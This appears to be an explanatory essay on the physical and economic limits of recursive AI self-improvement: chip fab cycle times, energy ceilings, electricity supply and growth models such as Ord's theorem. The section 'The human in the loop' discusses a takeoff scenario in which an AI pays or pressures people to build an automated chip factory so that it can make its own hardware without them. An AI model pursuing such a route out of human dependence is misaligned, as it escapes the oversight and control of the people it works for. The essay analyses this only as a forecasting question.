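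AI now also does some of the engineers' work. Tom's Hardware describes several examples from TSMC's 2026 technology symposium. Scheduling software assigns wafers to machines, though TSMC didn't disclose how much this helps. Generative AI searches for machine settings close to the physical limits of the equipment. Another system uses live readings to determine when a machine's chamber needs cleaning, so technicians don't stop the machine too early. TSMC also uses AI to compare and adjust the verification settings of new machines, which has cut the time to bring them into volume production by more than 20%.

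| Job | What software and machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and processing wafers | Nearly everything | Deal with exceptions |
| Scheduling and settings | Assign wafers, tune recipes | Set priorities, approve major changes |
| Maintenance | Predict when it is due | Open machines, clean and replace parts |
| Diagnosing faults | Flag odd readings, narrow down causes | Solve unfamiliar faults |
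| Installing machines | Compare and adjust settings | Assemble, connect and align |
| Construction | Planning and some prefabrication | Most of the physical work |
| Suppliers, customers and permits | Forecasts and paperwork | Negotiate, sign and vote |

Installing chipmaking equipment can take months and requires skilled workers. ASML delivered Rapidus's ultraviolet printing machine in December 2024, and it printed its first pattern on 1 April 2025. In 2023 TSMC postponed the start of its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers there to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help.

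Much of the knowledge needed to make chips isn't written down in a form that a newcomer could follow. Rapidus licensed its 2-nanometre process from IBM but still sent more than 150 engineers to IBM's site in New York to learn it. About 80 of them later returned to Japan to transfer and tune the process. TSMC starts its newest technologies in Taiwan because the fab and research staff need to work closely together. An AI that learned only from documents would miss a good deal of this knowledge, though it could capture more from machine logs and experiments.

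The remaining delays involve trust and authority, and faster design work does little to shorten them. Wei says a TSMC customer needs about five years to understand a process, try it on test chips and prepare for production, so switching manufacturers is slow. He and Musk also haven't settled who would run a shared Texas plant. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that Wei thinks TSMC should operate any such fab, while Musk intends Terafab to stay independent. Even Terafab's tax arrangements needed a public session of county commissioners.

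A fab could plausibly run unstaffed for a shift, and Korean newspapers reported in 2023 that Samsung was aiming for unstaffed fabs by 2030. But that goal is about running finished fabs. TSMC's published examples of automation are about deciding what a machine should do and when to service it, and technicians still do the servicing. General-purpose robots would have to handle repairs, installation and construction before a company could expand production without people.

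### If design took a week

Suppose AI cut a chip's design time to one week and every other stage stayed the same. If the whole cycle now takes T months, including D months of design, the new cycle would take T − D + 0.23 months, since a week is 0.23 months. That is shorter by a factor of T / (T − D + 0.23).

With Jalapeño's 34 months, nine of them for design, the new cycle would take 25.2 months, and the factor is 1.35.

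Ishimaru gives a different baseline of about three years from concept to shipping for a dedicated chip, but doesn't break that time down by stage. If design and checking take 24 of the 36 months, cutting them to one week would shorten the cycle to 12.2 months, making it about 2.9 times faster.

| Example | Whole cycle | Design | Cycle with a one-week design | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño, to peak production | 34 months | 9 months | 25.2 months | 1.35 |
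| Ishimaru's dedicated chip, assumed split | 36 months | 24 months | 12.2 months | 2.9 |

Faster design soon stops helping. Even designing the chip in one second would raise the factors only to 1.36 and 3.0. Cutting each of Jalapeño's two trips through the fab from 120 days to Rapidus's 50 would save another 4.6 months and raise its factor from 1.35 to 1.65.

Chip companies can release chips more often by overlapping their projects. Nvidia can launch a new generation every year, although each one takes much longer than that, because several teams work at once. But a team that starts before the previous chip exists can't use that chip to design its own. Each round of the feedback loop, in which a better system makes the next improvement, therefore still takes the full cycle.

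### The human in the loop

People who doubt a sudden takeoff, meaning a rise to vastly superhuman AI too quickly for anyone to respond, have long relied on this delay. In an old version of the argument from online forums, a program would have to pay or pressure people to build each better machine, and each round would take years. The rest of the world would keep improving in the meantime, so the program would never suddenly pull ahead.

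The reply is that people are in the loop now but don't have to stay there. The program could have them build an automated chip factory, and once the factory works, the program can make its own hardware. People are then needed only for the rounds it takes to produce computers capable of designing such a factory, plus one final round to build it. If today's hardware is already good enough to design the factory, only the final round remains.

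A sceptic can answer that the final round is much bigger than the others, because the factory would need to make or obtain printing machines, pure chemicals, spare parts and robots to repair everything, as well as chips. Even a very clever AI would lack many of the facts it needed and would make expensive mistakes. Evidence from 2026 supports this objection. TSMC, which knows more about fabs than anyone, needs three to five years to build and ramp up another one, even with the help of an industry of suppliers.

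The reply still succeeds against the strong form of the argument, that human involvement will always slow progress, because none of the listed human jobs looks impossible for machines in principle. The delay comes from how factories work today, and it applies only to the two chip loops.

Both sides overstate the importance of people, though. A wafer spends most of its four months in the fab waiting in queues or being processed, and it would do both in an unstaffed fab too. An AI that owned the fab could keep the queues short by leaving machines idle, but it would make fewer chips. Rapidus hopes to get urgent lots through its fab in 15 days. Even if every wafer moved that fast, a fab could make only about 24 successive versions of a design a year, and fewer after allowing time for masks, packaging and tests.

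## How do energy and physical law limit each improvement?

Even a fab with no queues would use energy on every wafer, and its chips would use far more once they were running. Changing a program's hardware involves three uses of energy, which differ enormously in size: rewriting a configuration, running the chip and making a new chip.

| Step | Approximate energy in joules |
|---|---|
| Rewriting a 100-megabyte FPGA configuration, theoretical minimum | 2.3 × 10^-12 |
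| Reading the same configuration file from memory in practice | 0.004 |
| Running one of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin GPUs for a second | 1,800 |
| Making one of Google's Trillium chips | up to 3 billion |

### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must give off when it erases a bit, now called the Landauer limit. A memory made of a box with a single gas molecule inside shows where this limit comes from. The box stores a 0 if the molecule is in the left half and a 1 if it is in the right half. Erasing the bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, which can be done by pushing a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half.

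At temperature T, the molecule presses on the piston with an average pressure of kT / V, where V is the volume still open to it and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The total work to halve the volume is kT × ln 2. The walls keep the molecule at a steady temperature, so it gains no energy, and all the work leaves the box as heat. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, that is 1.38 × 10^-23 × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

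Any other memory has the same minimum. Erasing a bit reduces its possible states from two to one, which lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, and under the second law of thermodynamics the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. Cooling the computer doesn't lower the total minimum energy. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit for erasure falls to 0.7 × 10^-21 joules, but even a perfect refrigerator needs another 2.1 × 10^-21 joules to pump that heat up to room temperature.

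A 100-megabyte configuration file has 800 million bits. At the thermodynamic minimum of 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit, overwriting the old file takes at least 2.3 × 10^-12 joules, which a Rubin GPU uses in about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second). *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) as the energy needed to read a bit from main memory, so fetching the whole file takes about 0.004 joules. That is nearly two billion times the minimum but still negligible. Thermodynamics therefore doesn't prevent a chip from rewiring itself, although an FPGA, once reconfigured, needs more power than an ASIC for the same work.

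### Repaying the energy in a new chip

Chipmakers seldom publish how much energy goes into a chip, but some publish the greenhouse gas emissions. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, traced the emissions of five of Google's TPUs from mining to disposal. Making and shipping a Trillium chip emits the equivalent of 323 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Adding the chip's share of the host computer and the data-centre building brings the total to 692 kilograms.

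Google's electricity emitted an average of 366 grams per kilowatt-hour in 2023, before any credit for clean energy it bought. If the 323 kilograms came entirely from such electricity, they would correspond to about 880 kilowatt-hours, or 3 billion joules. The actual energy use is probably lower, because fabs also release greenhouse gases directly. Nvidia's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* reports similar emissions for a different chip, about 290 kilograms per GPU, nearly half of it from the memory.

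Running a Trillium and its share of the server for six years emits about 5,760 kilograms, so the 692 kilograms equal less than nine months of operation. *More than Carbon* (2025), a study of Nvidia's older A100, estimates that running the chips accounted for about 96% of the fossil resources consumed in training GPT-4.

A more efficient chip offsets its manufacturing emissions by using less electricity for the same work. Both Google studies spread those emissions over six years of operations. The time needed to offset them, in months, is 72 × manufacturing / (old running − new running), with all emissions in grams per 10^18 operations.

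| Replacement | Manufacturing | Running, old chip | Running, new chip | Payback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v5e by Trillium | 38 | 793 | 316 | 6 months |
| v4 by v5p | 58 | 709 | 605 | 40 months |
| v5p by Ironwood | about 17 | 712 | 195 | 2 to 3 months |

The Ironwood row uses figures from *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), which gives a higher operating figure for the v5p than the earlier study. A large improvement breaks even within months, while the 17% gain from v4 to v5p takes more than three years.

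Even with a one-week design stage, Jalapeño's schedule implies a new chip generation about every 25 months. At that pace, a big improvement would save several times its manufacturing energy before the next chip arrived. But AI companies short of computing power keep the old chips running too, so their total electricity use rises.

### How far chips are from the limit

Efficiency therefore matters more than embodied energy, and the Landauer limit can be used to estimate how much further it can improve. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives a rough calculation. One joule can erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it loses at least 8 bits, which the paper rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That gives a maximum of 3 × 10^19 operations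 per joule. Chips at the time managed about 10^13, so efficiency could improve by at most a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Nvidia's Rubin GPU provides a good recheck. Nvidia rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these GPUs at 7 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second, or 7 × 10^12 per joule. That figure includes the energy used for cooling and networking, whereas the chip alone reaches nearly 10^13 per joule. Both the rating and the limit depend on the precision of the numbers. The table assumes that the number of bits erased is proportional to the length of the numbers, and it uses the unrounded Landauer limit.

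| Precision | Rubin site, operations per joule | Bits erased per operation | Limit, operations per joule | Orders of magnitude left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.4 × 10^13 | 5 | 7 × 10^19 | 6.7 |
| 8-bit | 7 × 10^12 | 10 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 6.7 |
| 16-bit | 1.6 × 10^12 | 20 | 1.7 × 10^19 | 7.0 |

The estimate holds up, but these figures are all peak ratings. Across Google's data centres, Trillium chips did about 3 × 10^11 operations per joule, roughly a tenth of what they would have done at their peak rate on the same power. Software that kept the chips busier could recover some of the difference without new hardware.

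The assumption that a multiplication erases only 10 bits is generous. Ho and colleagues describe a standard 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. The same layout for 8-bit numbers has 64 AND gates and 56 adders, with 176 outputs in total. In ordinary logic every output overwrites its previous value, so one multiplication can erase up to 176 bits. That cuts the room for improvement to about 5.5 orders of magnitude.

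The need for reliability further reduces the room for improvement. An energy barrier holds a stored bit in place, but random heat can push the bit over it with a probability of about e^(-E/kT) per attempt, where E is the height of the barrier. At the Landauer energy, this probability is one-half. A chip with 100 billion transistors and a billion clock ticks a second has 10^20 chances for such an error every second, so a barrier of 60 kT, about 87 times the Landauer energy, would allow about one error every two weeks. Ordinary logic turns that energy into heat each time it switches, which leaves room for about 3.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, a factor of 3,000 and a thousand times less than the headline estimate.

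### The ceiling for ordinary chips

Nearly all chips use CMOS, a technology that pairs two kinds of transistor so that almost no current flows except when they switch. Ho and colleagues estimated its ceiling by adding the energy of the transistors that switch in one operation to the energy of charging the wires between them. They gave each quantity a range. For example, a switch takes 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules, an operation needs 30 to 3,000 switches, and the supply voltage lies between 0.1 and 0.6 volts. (They use 4 × 10^-21 joules for the Landauer limit, which omits the factor ln 2, but the ranges are far too wide for this to matter.)

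Random sampling from these ranges gave a central estimate for the limit of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The work of multiplying grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, the leading chip in 2023, performed 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, about 207 times fewer. The estimate is uncertain by a factor of about five either way, so the remaining possible improvement could have been anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold.

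Three years of progress have not changed this gap much. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth*, a Rubin GPU draws roughly 1.8 kilowatts, which puts it about 130 times below the ceiling at 16 bits, 120 times at 8 bits and 240 times at 4 bits. The gap is larger at 4 bits because the conversion assumes that cutting numbers from 16 bits to 4 improves efficiency by a factor of 16, whereas Rubin's improves only by a factor of nine.

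The energy efficiency of Google's TPUs has improved at the rate given in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). It rose 30-fold in eight years, but a factor of two came from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. The remaining 15-fold gain works out to 40% a year.

The ceiling depends on the technology staying roughly the same. Ho and colleagues left out optical connections, computing inside memory and carbon nanotube wiring, any of which might raise it. New technology has made a forecast of this kind wrong before. In the early 2000s, forecasters expected leakage, the current that seeps through switched-off transistors, to dominate chips' power use. Chipmakers then adopted transistors with raised fins, which the gate can close off much better. At an older transistor's leakage rate, the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste about 520 watts,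 while the same number of finned transistors might leak only about a hundredth of a watt.

### Wires, memory and heat

The energy used by wiring is harder to reduce through redesign. A wire on a chip has a capacitance of about 2 picofarads per centimetre, which has barely changed in well over a decade. Charging one centimetre of wire to 0.7 volts takes about half a picojoule (½ × 2 × 0.7²), however small the transistors at its ends. By comparison, a 16-bit arithmetic operation takes about 0.15 picojoules.

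Main memory is further away, and reading from it takes more energy. At 5 picojoules a bit, fetching one 16-bit number takes 80 picojoules, enough for more than 500 operations. AI chips are therefore designed to use each number many times before fetching another.

Supplying chips with data is getting harder because arithmetic has improved faster than memory. Between 2017 and 2025, the peak speed of Google's training chips rose about 100-fold, while the speed at which they could read memory rose about tenfold. The 2017 chip, TPU v2, could fetch one byte for every 66 operations, and the 2025 chip, Ironwood, can fetch one for every 630. If the Rubin GPU's memory used 5 picojoules a bit, running it at its full 19.2 terabytes a second would take about 770 watts, over 40% of the GPU's power. Rubin's stacked memory sits closer to the processor and probably uses less, but improving only the multipliers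 would not reduce the power needed to read memory.

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses ends up as heat. The H100 gives off 700 watts from about eight square centimetres, roughly ten times as much heat per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. If the heat can't escape quickly enough, the chip has to run more slowly or leave some circuits idle. An AI that packed twice as many multipliers into the same area would gain little unless each operation also used less energy.

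Cooling whole racks is becoming a problem too. By 2027, a server rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much peak power as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Less than half the power entering an AI data centre reaches the chips, and cooling takes a significant share of the rest (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*).

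### Running a computation backwards

The Landauer limit applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate destroys information because three different pairs of inputs produce an output of 0. A Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It passes two bits through unchanged and flips a third bit only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up holding the AND of the other two, and applying the gate again restores it to 0.

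A computer built from such gates fills up with leftover bits, and erasing them would use the energy the gates saved. In 1973 Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this. The computer works out the answer, copies it, and then runs the computation in reverse to clear the leftover bits. Works in Progress compares this to a hiker retracing their steps.

This alone would hardly help a real chip, which loses far more energy by charging and discharging its wires abruptly than the Landauer limit requires. Abrupt charging wastes ½CV², where C is the capacitance and V the voltage. Adiabatic switching, which raises the voltage gradually over a time t through a resistance R, wastes only about (RC/t) × CV², so taking twice as long halves the loss. The circuit can recover the charge only if it also un-computes the result. *RENESIS* (2026), which presents a tool for converting ordinary circuit designs into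 reversible ones, reports a trade-off between speed and energy of about one for one.

Vaire Computing's Ice River chip used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who works at the London company, says it was the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. Its circuits were simple, mostly adders and shift registers, because the company had put more effort into the power supply, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit*.

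No one has yet developed such a chip into an AI accelerator. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but none was complex enough to sell. He blames the inductor, the coil in the power supply that stores the recovered energy, because ordinary coils lose too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors, which have to be kept very cold. He estimates that one layer of them would be enough for a small chip that controls a quantum computer, but a GPU like Nvidia's B200 would need hundreds of layers.

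Reversible computing removes a theoretical barrier, but it would save money only if chips became very cheap compared with electricity. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Suppose a reversible version ran at a tenth of the speed, used a tenth of the energy per operation and cost the same to make. Matching one H100 would take ten of them, which would save $2,700 on electricity and add $270,000 in chips. With fabs booked years ahead, the extra chips would also be hard to get at any price.

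### Finding the electricity

More computation requires better efficiency or more electricity. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to the IEA, which expects their consumption to reach about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. AI data centres are growing faster. Their total capacity reached about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

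Forecasts of data centre electricity demand differ widely. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI, calculates that AI data centres in the United States alone could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade if the trend continues. At full load, they would use about 877 terawatt-hours a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use. The IEA's central forecast is lower because the agency expects bottlenecks. Grid connections are slow, orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, and a data centre with its own gas plant has to build 30% to 70% extra generating capacity to be reliable.

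Ostrovsky thinks the United States will probably find enough power, because companies that can afford the chips can also afford the electricity. xAI, for example, brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days by installing gas turbines. Data centres could also cut back when demand peaks. Giving up 0.25% of their annual consumption this way would free 76 gigawatts of existing grid capacity, though the technical difficulties are considerable.

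High prices eventually increase supply, so the optimistic view seems more likely to be right over a decade. But turbine factories, like fabs, take time to expand, so the IEA's caution is easier to justify for the next few years. Jouppi and colleagues report that performance per watt now matters more to chip designers than performance per dollar. At a site with a fixed power supply, physical computation can increase only through better efficiency, which ordinary CMOS could improve by at most 120-fold to 240-fold.

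The long-term limits on electricity are much higher. Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and could take 10% to 30%, a hundredfold increase. They also allowed for Earth-based solar power to increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these increases give a factor of 300,000, which they rounded down to 5 orders of magnitude.

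AI has already used up part of the hundredfold. If it drew its 30 gigawatts all year, it would use about 0.8% of the world's electricity, so it could grow 12 to 37 times before reaching the 10% to 30% share. The combined estimate barely changes, at 4.6 to 5 orders of magnitude, because most of it comes from the solar power.

The growth in energy use is extremely ambitious. The world economy uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the planet. Multiplying energy use by 3,000 would mean capturing about a third of that sunlight. The further 9 orders of magnitude would come from capturing the Sun's whole output with collectors in space. Physics doesn't rule this out, but that possibility is of very little use for predicting the next few rounds of chip improvement.

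### When each ceiling would start to matter

How soon a ceiling matters depends on its height and on how fast AI approaches it. The table extends recent trends, which probably overstates that speed, since progress usually slows near a ceiling.

| Ceiling | Room left | Pace assumed | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 30% of today's electricity | 12 to 37 times | Doubling every year | 4 to 5 years |
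| Conventional CMOS | 120 to 240 times | 40% a year | 14 to 16 years |
| Earth-based solar power | 36,000 to 110,000 times | Doubling every year | 15 to 17 years |
| Landauer limit, 8-bit operations | 5 million times | 40% a year | 46 years |

The limit set by existing electricity supply is the nearest but also the easiest to raise, because the world can build more power stations. The CMOS limit is firmer. Reaching it would take a 120-fold to 240-fold improvement, or seven to eight doublings. If each doubling needed a new generation of chips, and generations came every 25 months, that would take 15 to 17 years. If AI made chip research ten times faster and chips improved ten times faster as a result, it would take about a year and a half. But for CMOS to run out sooner than 15 to 17 years, each generation would have to bring much more than a doubling, or fabs would have to produce new generations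 much faster.

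## What does a slow step do to a positive feedback loop?

A feedback loop might make each chip generation a bigger improvement and shorten the wait between generations. Both changes speed up growth, but only a shrinking wait can make the growth curve reach infinity by a particular date.

### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of recursive self-improvement start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

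Here A measures how good AI is at the work of improving AI, dA/dt is how fast A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much faster improvement gets as the AI gets better. When A doubles, the speed rises by a factor of 2^r, but A must also rise twice as far to double again. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

The table shows what this means if A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year.

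| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | A straight line |
| 0.5 | 0.83 years | 1.17 years | 1.66 years | With the square of time |
| 1 | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | 0.69 years | Exponential |
| 1.5 | 0.59 years | 0.41 years | 0.29 years | Infinite at year 2 |

Any r above zero gives positive feedback, because a better AI then improves faster. If r is between 0 and 1, A grows by more each year than the year before, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the last one, so infinitely many fit into a finite period. This is called singular growth, and in the model A reaches infinity at a finite date.

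Positive feedback therefore doesn't necessarily make progress accelerate. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that a better AI may not help with the research activities that hold development back, and that more research may not produce better systems. Either problem would weaken the feedback loop.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how economists calculate r. They assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ, where λ is usually below 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. They also assume that ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of A cuts its percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the AI's efficiency doubles the number of researchers, and r is 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, each doubling of A multiplies research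 effort by 1.74 and difficulty by 1.41, so the growth rate rises by 23%.

Some writers use r for the ratio λ/β instead. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) does this and cites estimates above 1 for software. Both versions of r cross 1 where λ equals β, though their values otherwise differ.

### Felten's doubts

Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, argued against an intelligence explosion in a series of blog posts around the start of 2018. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* says that he knew of no theoretical reason to expect infinite growth, and that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that human output had grown faster than exponentially over the long run. World population once grew by 0.001% a year, then by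 0.01%, 0.1% and eventually 1%, which shortened its doubling time from about 69,000 years to about 70.

That history supports both men. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall that in 1960 three researchers fitted two thousand years of population data with a curve that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The curve fitted the past well, but population growth began to slow by about 1970.

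In the next post, on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, Felten argued that the growth might not even be exponential. Chess programs had improved in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, as measured by Elo points, the standard measure of playing strength, while their computing power and the quality of their algorithms had both grown exponentially. He suggested that designing better machines might work the same way, with the speed of improvement proportional to the logarithm of intelligence.

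On that assumption, doubling a machine's intelligence from 1,000 to 2,000 units speeds up its progress by only 10%, and doubling it from one million to two million speeds it up by only 5%. After a time T, intelligence has grown roughly in proportion to T × log T, barely faster than a straight line, so the feedback is always positive but doesn't cause explosive growth.

The chess record is a good counterexample to Good's word "unquestionably", but it is weak evidence about how machine design behaves. Ord notes that Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. The record also covers only half of a feedback loop, because a stronger chess program doesn't help anyone write the next one. Felten said only that he found such diminishing returns very plausible, and that believers in an explosion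 had the burden of proof.

### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

An early model of such an explosion centred on hardware. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of machine learning, assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years and that this pace depended on the number of computer scientists. Once AI matched the capacity of all the human computer scientists, the combined community would be twice as big and the cost would halve every two years. Cheaper computing would then allow more artificial computer scientists, who would cut the cost faster still.

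In Solomonoff's equations, the community's growth rate ends up proportional to the square of its size, which is the growth equation with r at 2. He calculated that the community would reach infinite size after about 4.6 years if the annual budget could buy, at the starting price, as much AI capacity as the whole human community had. With a tenth of that budget it would take about 11.1 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. A hundredfold cut in spending delayed the infinity by about 17 years but did not remove it. Solomonoff did not believe the infinity would happen. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down, and that the weak point here was the assumption that costs would keep falling.

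In Ord's simpler version of the model, computers double in speed after two years. The digital researchers who work on them then think twice as fast too, so the next doubling takes only one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ..., is 4 years.

By the 30th doubling, the researchers have about a tenth of a second to design the new computer, build it and move onto it. Thinking faster can shorten the design work, but it doesn't make a furnace heat a wafer any sooner. If no doubling can take less than six months, the first three still happen on schedule, at years 2, 3 and 3.5, and the rest follow every half year.

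| Time | No minimum | Six-month minimum | Two-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Year 3.5 | 8 times | 8 times | 2 times |
| Year 4 | Infinite | 16 times | 4 times |
| Year 6 | | 256 times | 8 times |
| Year 10 | | 65,536 times | 32 times |

With the six-month minimum, the computers' speed doubles 16 times by year 10, making them about 65,000 times as fast as at the start. With a two-year minimum, the researchers' extra speed makes no difference, because the doublings never get faster than the first one. Jalapeño's schedule implies a similar time, 25 months, even with a one-week design stage.

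The loop may reach physical limits before the minimum matters much. If the doublings had to come from the energy efficiency of ordinary chips, efficiency could improve only another 120-fold to 240-fold, or seven to eight doublings. The loop with a six-month minimum would complete seven doublings by year 5.5, and the loop with no minimum would do so just before year 4, so the slow step would delay the ceiling by only about a year and a half.

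### Ord's theorem

Ord generalises this point to each of the feedback loops in AI. The growth equation treats improvement as smooth, but these loops improve in steps. He compares them to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. Nobody notices steps that short, but when each one takes months or years, the equation can be wrong.

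He therefore counts rounds. A_n is the AI's ability after n rounds of the loop, and T_n is the generation time of round n, or how long that round takes. Singular growth requires two things:

- The Zeno condition: the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. The name refers to Zeno's paradox of a runner who has to cover infinitely many ever-shorter stretches.
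- The boundlessness condition: if the rounds went on forever, A would eventually pass every finite level.

Ord's theorem is that A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and A grows without limit over successive rounds. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds can finish by any given date, and finitely many finite gains can't make A infinite. If A can never pass some level, it stays finite however many rounds finish. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by some date, and by then A has passed every level.

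A minimum generation time breaks the Zeno condition because only a finite number of rounds can finish in a finite time. If every round takes at least six months, at most 20 can finish in ten years, however much each one achieves. Growth can still be very fast. If each round adds the square of the AI's current ability, an ability of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. But it stays finite after any number of rounds, whereas the continuous version of this rule, with r = 2, reaches infinity in a finite time.

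Exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, round n takes 1/n units of time, so the rounds get shorter but their total time is infinite. Each round multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A passes 10^600 within four rounds, which take about two units of time, but it never reaches infinity. In another example, round n takes 1/n^1.01 units and adds only 1/n to A. These rounds shorten very slightly faster, so infinitely many of them finish within about 101 units of time, and A reaches infinity. The theorem is a poor guide to how dangerous a loop is, because the second loop meets its conditions and the first doesn't, even though the first grows far faster early on.

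The doubling time of A can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays fixed. Suppose a new chip generation arrives every two years, and successive generations are 2, 4, 16 and 256 times as good as their predecessors. The average doubling time within each generation falls from two years to one year, then to six months and three months, as in Solomonoff's model. By year 8 the chips are 32,768 times as good as at the start, but A does not reach infinity in finite time because each generation still takes two years.

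Labs adopt improvements all the time rather than in separate rounds, and Li and colleagues model this with a smooth process that includes a delay. The research workforce at any moment consists of the AI that existed a fixed time earlier, while the difficulty of new ideas depends on the present state of the art. Over any period as long as the delay, that workforce is already determined and finite, so it can produce only finite progress. The same is true of every later period, so any fixed delay, however short, prevents progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, whatever the value of r.

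Growth in Li and colleagues' model is still very fast. With λ/β at 1.386 and a delay of three months, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. An AI that had improved tenfold would have improved a hundredfold 6.4 months later, then 10,000-fold, then 100-million-fold. By the same formula, each of those steps would take about 51 months with a two-year delay. Li and colleagues caution that the proof doesn't cover a system with another feedback channel that works instantly. No real channel is instant, but rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds, and a slow chip loop doesn't delay a fast loop that runs beside it.

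### From faster growth to a plateau

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times close to zero. His example loops take decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet printing, months for better training methods, and seconds for better tools around a model. He expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements soon, because each affects only a small part of what makes an AI good at research.

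If the generation time falls to some minimum, and each round multiplies the AI's ability by a constant factor, he expects this sequence:

0. People do the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI takes over more of the work. The generation time falls, so growth is faster than exponential.
2. The generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
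3. The AI approaches some limit on its ability, and growth levels off.

Solomonoff's model with the six-month minimum is in phase 1 until year 3.5 and then enters phase 2. Phase 2 could end at the limit of intelligence itself, but Ord lists other possible ceilings, such as the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do, and a shortage of training data on subjects that people seldom write about. The order of the phases depends on Ord's assumptions. If each round brought a bigger improvement than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential after the generation time stopped falling.

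During phase 1, it would be hard to tell where the growth was heading. Suppose an AI's ability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the growth rate kept rising by ten points a month, ability would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would be over a thousand times higher after a year but would never become infinite, though many readers of the economic models would take the first three months for singular growth. Since past growth alone can't show whether growth is singular, Ord suggests that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times.

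The software loop has a slow step of its own, the training run. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives rough, tentative estimates of its effect from a simple spreadsheet model. Having to retrain makes a software explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Except with very extreme assumptions, the explosion then takes more than ten months in the first case and more than seven in the second. So retraining slows the explosion but doesn't prevent it.

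### Burtsev's delay

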